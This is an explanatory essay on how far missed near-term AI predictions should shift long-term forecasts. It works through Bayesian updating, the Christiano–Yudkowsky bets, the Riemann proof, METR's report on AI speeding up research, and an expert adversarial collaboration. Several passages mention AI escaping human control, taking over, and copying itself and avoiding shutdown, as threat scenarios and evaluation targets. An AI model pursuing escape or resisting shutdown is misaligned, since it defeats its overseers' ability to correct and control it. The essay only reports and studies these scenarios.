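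If Yudkowsky won the bet, he would have forecast only that progress is hard to predict. Someone who expects AI to stall next year might bet against the same list of forecasts and win for the opposite reason. A win for Yudkowsky would weaken Christiano's case for smooth progress, but it would not show that AI will become superhuman, let alone that it will kill everyone.

A bet that Cotra suggested during the 2021 exchange would have been more informative. She proposed betting on whether more than a set number of performance measures in a basket would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Someone who bet on upward breaks would not win if the measures stalled. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they could settle the terms. He worried about how Christiano would define a break, and he expected them both to arrive at similar odds from the same past data. He also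 expected many individual benchmarks to stay on trend, partly because developers work to improve their scores on them.

### When human institutions set the pace

Even if AI exceeds people at nearly all tasks, its effects on society might take much longer to appear. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI a transformative technology. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly the technology improves.

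Kapoor and colleagues classify views by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. Many AI company leaders take the potential seriously but often ignore the obstacles, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics. Others take the obstacles seriously but treat existing professions and organizations as fixed, and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which counts even technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet as "normal".

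Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a new drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cut discovery to a month, the total would fall only from twelve years to about eight. Halving the length of the trials as well would bring it down to about four. They therefore go on to ask how to make testing faster, for example by simulating some of it on computers.

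They also question forecasts of explosive progress in which AI takes over AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, which most tests of that ability use, and its performance on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI can't yet do such research, but only weak evidence about what it will be able to do in ten years. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

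Their view of the pace of change is also a long-term forecast, and it is supported in a similar way to the chess example. Laws, habits and the time people need to learn new ways of working slow down many technologies, so a forecaster can expect delays without knowing which obstacle will cause them. The length of the delays is harder to predict. They could be much shorter if AI can do the work of reorganizing companies, or if new firms built around AI replace the old ones.

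The forecast also assumes that AI's effects will come mostly through human institutions. The clinical trial rules that slow down a law-abiding company would not slow down a superintelligent system that had escaped human control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence built with today's methods to escape, so evidence about how slowly hospitals and companies adopt AI does little to settle their disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues.

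## Deciding how far a missed prediction should change a long-term forecast

Slow adoption of AI in hospitals is weak evidence for either Yudkowsky's or Kapoor's view, because both could have expected it. An observation favors a view only if it was more probable under that view than under the alternatives. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the observation if a claim is true by its probability if the claim is false.

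### Updating by likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure of a long-term claim, which means odds of 4 to 1, and a near-term prediction then misses. Suppose also that the miss had a 50% chance of happening if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 0.83. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives 3.3 to 1, so the forecaster should now be 77% sure. If the 50% chance were 10% instead, and the 60% chance stayed the same, the new odds would be 0.67 to 1 and the forecaster should be only 40% sure.

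| Chance of the miss if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | An 80% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 77% |
| 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 1 | 80% |
| 20% | 10% | 2 | 89% |

A miss that had a 1% chance of happening whether or not the long-term claim is true would be very surprising, but it should leave an 80% forecast at 80%. A miss supports the claim if it was more likely to happen if the claim is true than if it is false.

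Forecasters have to judge both probabilities and can easily adjust them after seeing the result. Writing them down beforehand prevents this. It also exposes inconsistency, because the possible new forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is, must average out to the current one. In the 77% example, the miss had a 52% chance overall, so a hit would have to raise the forecast to 83%. By the same rule, someone who dismisses every miss as irrelevant can't count the hits as support.

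Kokotajlo and colleagues reason this way about researchers at AI companies, some of whom expect AI to automate research very soon. If nobody at these companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count at least slightly in its favor. Kokotajlo and colleagues give this evidence little weight because many other researchers expect automation later.

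### When several predictions miss together

If ten misses are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 0.83, together they multiply the odds by 0.16 and leave the forecaster 39% sure, although no single miss would have changed the forecast much.

Ten misses can be weaker evidence against a long-term claim than one if they share a cause. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a chip shortage that would make all ten predictions miss, and the shortage is equally likely whether or not the long-term claim is true. Each prediction's overall chance of missing can still be 50% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. But if all ten miss, the shortage is almost certainly the reason, because ten separate failures would be very unlikely. The forecaster should stay 80% sure of the claim, even though a single miss would have lowered the figure to 77%.

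The result is very different if the shared cause is a basic flaw in current methods that has a 10% chance of existing if the long-term claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Ten misses would then be strong evidence of the flaw and would leave the forecaster 50% sure of the claim. The number of misses is therefore a poor guide to how much they matter, and the forecaster has to work out what caused them and whether that cause bears on the claim.

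### Misses that show faster progress

Most of the large misses in AI forecasting since 2021 were underestimates, and a miss in that direction can make a long-term forecast more likely to be right. Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that AI will surpass experts at nearly all tasks by 2040, and a benchmark score then comes out far above their prediction. If a score that high had a 20% chance given that the claim is true and a 10% chance given that it is false, they should now be 75% sure of the claim.

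A missed prediction is also a reason to be less sure about exact dates. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 2045 and an 80% range from 2035 to 2055. After several large misses in which progress was faster than predicted, they might move the median to 2042 and widen the range to 2030–2070. Very early and very late arrival would both seem more likely. Endpoint forecasts have no date, so they would hardly change unless the faster progress also affected the argument for them.

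Progress can also fall between two forecasts and count against both. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced a 50% task time horizon of eight hours by August. The horizon didn't reach eight hours, but it was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about every 210 days historically. This was evidence against the very fast view and, somewhat, against the view that progress would continue at its old rate.

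### The Olympiad bet

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote down in advance how a missed prediction would change his long-term forecasts. He gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. If AI won gold, Christiano expected to raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He might also raise his chance of a "hard takeoff" (a very abrupt transition to powerful AI) from 30% to 50%.

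These changes imply likelihood ratios of 2 and 2.3. They also imply that if no AI had won gold, his chance of transformative AI by 2040 should have fallen from 25% to 23.7%, and his chance of a hard takeoff from 30% to 28.3%. These drops are small because he already thought a gold medal was unlikely.

The bet also gave a way to compare the two men. Yudkowsky's probability for a gold medal was twice Christiano's, so Christiano said a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which doubles the odds in his favor. Christiano's probability for no gold was only 1.1 times Yudkowsky's, so that result would have earned Christiano about an eighth of a bit. One commenter thought doubling anyone's credibility over this was far too much, given how little time either man had spent on the question. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change it much.

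He had other reasons for caution. Few people had invested in machine theorem proving, so the bet hardly tested his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields. There was also almost no trend to extrapolate. A commenter who had judged mathematics competitions pointed out that a specialized program without much general ability might win gold in a year when the problems happened to suit computers.

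AI won gold in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost. He had planned to update less if AI won without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that AI could already solve the easy and medium problems, so the medal mainly showed that it had become more reliable.

Someone who had not followed AI since 2022 should still have changed their mind considerably, but someone who had followed it should have made most of that change before the medal, in response to the earlier results that made gold likely. For example, if by June 2025 a forecaster thought gold had a 70% chance if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 and a 60% chance if it would not, the likelihood ratio for the medal was only 1.17.

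### The Riemann hypothesis

In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, could distinguish their views. Yudkowsky thought that a proof before AI greatly sped up world economic growth would fit his view better, because he saw no reason for impressive feats to wait for large profits. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of an automated proof before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. The next day he said that such a proof would not surprise him much. He expected formal mathematics to come somewhere in the middle of the useful things AI might learn to do, and 7% growth to come fairly late.

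Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky's probability was above 90%, which would have given a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 if a proof came first. Yudkowsky didn't accept that number. He offered about 65% if AGI was relatively far away and 40% if it would come within about five years, but these were his probabilities for a proof before the end of the world. He never gave a firm probability for Christiano's question, so dividing his numbers by Christiano's doesn't give a likelihood ratio.

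The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026, when world growth was far below 7%. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean verified it. Whether the proof was "automated" is debatable. In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

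If the proof counts as automated, something Christiano gave a one-in-three chance has happened, which is unremarkable for a single forecast. The result fits Yudkowsky's description of his own view somewhat better, but neither man's numbers show how much better.

Three months earlier, an Anthropic employee had asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which says that, for a certain function, the zeros that determine how the primes are distributed all lie on one line. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. A second attempt raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the techniques Claude had used to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

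The August statement may have been correct even though a proof followed in November. It concerned particular techniques, and Alpöge describes the November proof as a descendant of an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. His timeline of the advances behind the proof begins in October. The statement also gave no date, so it should not have been read as a prediction that a proof was years away.

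Forecasters who did give dates chose ones that were far too late. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but still far from 2026. Claude had given a 0.05% chance that this kind of effort would succeed within a 40-day window. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's biggest mistake was to ignore the possibility that someone was asking because a proof already existed.

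How much a nine-year error should change a long-term forecast depends on what mathematical ability implies about other abilities. Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance that AI will surpass experts at nearly all tasks by 2035. The first thinks mathematical and general ability advance together, and would have put the chance of a proof by 2026 at 10% if AI will surpass experts by 2035 and 2% if it won't. Now that the proof exists, this forecaster should raise the 30% to 68%. The second thinks mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check proofs, and would have put those chances at 5% and 4%, so should raise the forecast only to 35%.

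Yudkowsky reacted more like the first forecaster. He wrote that the methods should generalize to anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at improving AI. He also argued that AI's earlier successes might have been on famous problems that happened to be easy for it, whereas people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign.

Naming a problem in advance rules out choosing it after the fact, but it doesn't show that solving the problem requires general ability. In 2021, Yudkowsky himself suspected that the hypothesis might be "unfairly targetable" by methods still far from AGI. The proof doesn't settle whether he was right, so whether AI makes similar advances in work that computers can't check would be better evidence.

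Traders also reacted strongly in a market on P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Within about a week, they raised the chance that someone would settle it before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. A rise from 5% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 19. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but he also thought that 5% had been too low. If the chance had been 15% before the proof, a ratio of 5.7 would have been enough to reach 50%. Part of an apparent overreaction to one event can therefore be a late correction of an earlier mistake.

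### Grading *AI 2027* and moving its dates

The AI Futures Project has documented its revisions in more detail than most forecasters. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, described AI automating coding early in 2027 and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

They then stretched the scenario's schedule to match. From April 2025, the start of 2027 was 21 months away and the end of that year was 33 months away. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they delayed it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

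This method assumes a single speed applies to the whole scenario, but the individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on the task time horizon was at 66% of the pace on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Progress was at 104% of the pace the underlying model predicted.

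The overall figure also depended on how the two men grouped the predictions. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave 75%, and their median was 84%. But seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so to keep that subject from dominating the result, Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which gave 58 to 66%. Similarly, ten misses with a shared cause shouldn't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

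Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace is a miss for the scenario, but it may still be evidence for early AGI when compared with what people with other views expected. The scenario reaches superintelligence in 2027, and someone who expected AGI in 2050 would probably have expected progress to be less than 65% as fast.

| Date | Change in the forecasts |
|---|---|
| During 2025 | Dates moved later |
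| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gave even odds of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update thought that such AI would likely arrive in 2027 |

The April change had several causes, but the November change came mostly from a single report.

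### METR's November 2026 assessment

That report was METR's study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

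The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR also reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues took the report to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, which is roughly 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Their forecasting model simulates many possible futures under different assumptions, and they kept only the futures that matched this figure. This amounts to updating by likelihood ratio, because assumptions lose weight when few of their simulated futures match the figure.

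In the surviving futures, the median date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026 gave later dates, because it implied slower growth since then. Simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The latest date came from extending the trend in employees' estimates of how much AI sped up their work.

Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Such a surprise can mean that progress is faster than expected, or that something is wrong with the model or the measurement. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that both were sound, and the reported speedup had a 4% chance of appearing if they were and a 30% chance if they were not. After the report, the forecaster should put the chance that something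 is wrong at about 45%. Dates from the surviving simulations would then deserve much less trust, because they depend on the model being right. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

Others revised their views too. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. In 2022, Christiano had put only a 25% chance on transformative AI by 2040.

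Mowshowitz gave slightly less than even odds that AI would be able to take over AI research in 2027. He worried that some people were changing their forecasts too much, but he also thought many were making a change they should have made months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration. For people who already believed the companies, METR's report mostly confirmed what they expected, so they should have changed their forecasts less.

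### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he explains why he became less comfortable with that position.

His main objection is that faster AI research is not evidence that automated research would quickly produce superintelligence. Many people who expect superintelligence to arrive late think other obstacles will delay it, such as the difficulty of collecting data outside AI research. METR's report doesn't address those obstacles, so it shouldn't change their view of how quickly automated research would lead to superintelligence.

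METR's report can still change someone's overall forecast. Suppose they think AI has a 20% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2027 and that, if it does, superintelligence has a 30% chance of following by then. They would then give superintelligence a 6% chance by that date. If the report raises their estimate for automating AI research to 60% and the 30% stays the same, their forecast for superintelligence triples to 18%. Tadepalli's objection is a good reason not to jump to 50%, but it doesn't justify staying at 6%.

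He also doubts that AI's help explains most of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If that grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast in a model by Greenblatt, or nearly a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli has no figures for Anthropic's experiment compute, but he infers that it grew faster than usual, since a company should give its researchers more computing power when they become more productive. If he is right, AI caused part of that growth indirectly, and the two effects are harder to separate than either side's percentages suggest.

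Third, Tadepalli questions how much AI helps. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli had earlier shown that a sevenfold speedup would explain most of METR's result. He now calculates that if the speedup were that large, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. He suspects that its researchers would reject both trades.

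OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. At the median, they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates from this that individual work is about 1.3 times as fast, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. However, the question compared new AI with older AI, not with no AI, so the result probably understates the total effect. Tadepalli also thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

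He adds that Google DeepMind's latest models have caught up with its rivals' public models. If better internal AI were now the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. This evidence is modest because he accepts that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models. Naam also disputes the early dates. He found that the task lengths implied by *AI 2027* were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

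### Testing whether forecasters revise too much

Tadepalli calls the recent revisions to AGI dates "suspiciously asymmetric". On Metaculus, the date for the first general AI moved 16 years earlier between 2021 and 2023. Other forecasts remain much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 results, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The panel answered before METR's assessment and the Riemann proof.

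People who agree on how strong new evidence is can still disagree widely after taking it into account. Suppose the events of November were ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it will not. Someone who had given AGI by 2030 a 10% chance should now give it 53%, while someone who had given it 1% should now give it 9%. Both would have updated correctly, and they would still differ because they started from different estimates.

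*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021), by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, provides a test of whether forecasters revise too much or too little. It measures a forecast's uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the stated probability, so uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If forecasters update correctly, the sum of the squared changes in *p* should equal the fall in uncertainty, averaged over many forecasts. If the sum is consistently larger than the fall, they are revising too much, and if it is consistently smaller, they are revising too little.

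In April 2025, a hypothetical forecaster gave a milestone a 30% chance of happening before 2029. The forecaster lowered this to 20% at the end of that year, then raised it to 35% in April 2026 and 50% that November, a pattern similar to how the AI Futures Project's views changed. The squared changes are 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.055. Over the same period, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability, rose from 0.21 to 0.25 instead of falling.

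When the outcome is known, the forecast will go from 50% to either 0% or 100%. That change adds 0.25 to the squared changes and reduces *p*(1 − *p*) by 0.25. The squared changes will then total 0.305 and uncertainty will have fallen by 0.21 overall, so the forecaster will have moved about 45% more than the average that the test allows.

One path like this proves very little, because the rule holds only on average. For example, a forecast that heads will win the best of three fair coin tosses starts at 50% and rises to 75% if the first toss is heads. If the second is also heads, the forecast rises to 100%, and the squared changes total 0.125. If the second is tails, the forecast returns to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.375. In both cases, *p*(1 − *p*) falls by 0.25. By symmetry, the same totals apply when the first toss is tails.

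Half of all games end after two tosses and half need a third, so the squared changes in a game add up to 0.25 on average. A perfect forecaster will therefore seem to overreact by 50% in half of the games and underreact by 50% in the other half.

Telling a bad forecaster from an unlucky one takes many separate forecasts. A hundred people's forecasts of AGI wouldn't count as separate, because they all concern the same event and one report can change them all on the same day.

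The test also requires probabilities for a fixed event, and a median date can move even if nobody's view changes. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, the median date is always about 13.5 years away, so it moves one year later with every year the event doesn't happen. Metaculus's median moved 16 years earlier, so it did reflect a change of view, but ChatGPT appeared during that period and may have justified a large change.

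### Finding near-term questions that matter

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that could change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute organized it with 22 participants. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

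The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would, on average, change their long-term estimates the most. A good question had an uncertain answer that could greatly change someone's estimate. One of the strongest was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

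Discussion during the project didn't move either group substantially toward the other's view. Each group could accept most of what might happen by 2030 without changing its mind about 2100.

The skeptics and the concerned participants agreed much more when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. Much of their disagreement about 2100 may therefore have been about how soon AI would become powerful enough to cause such harm, and about which harms count as a catastrophe.
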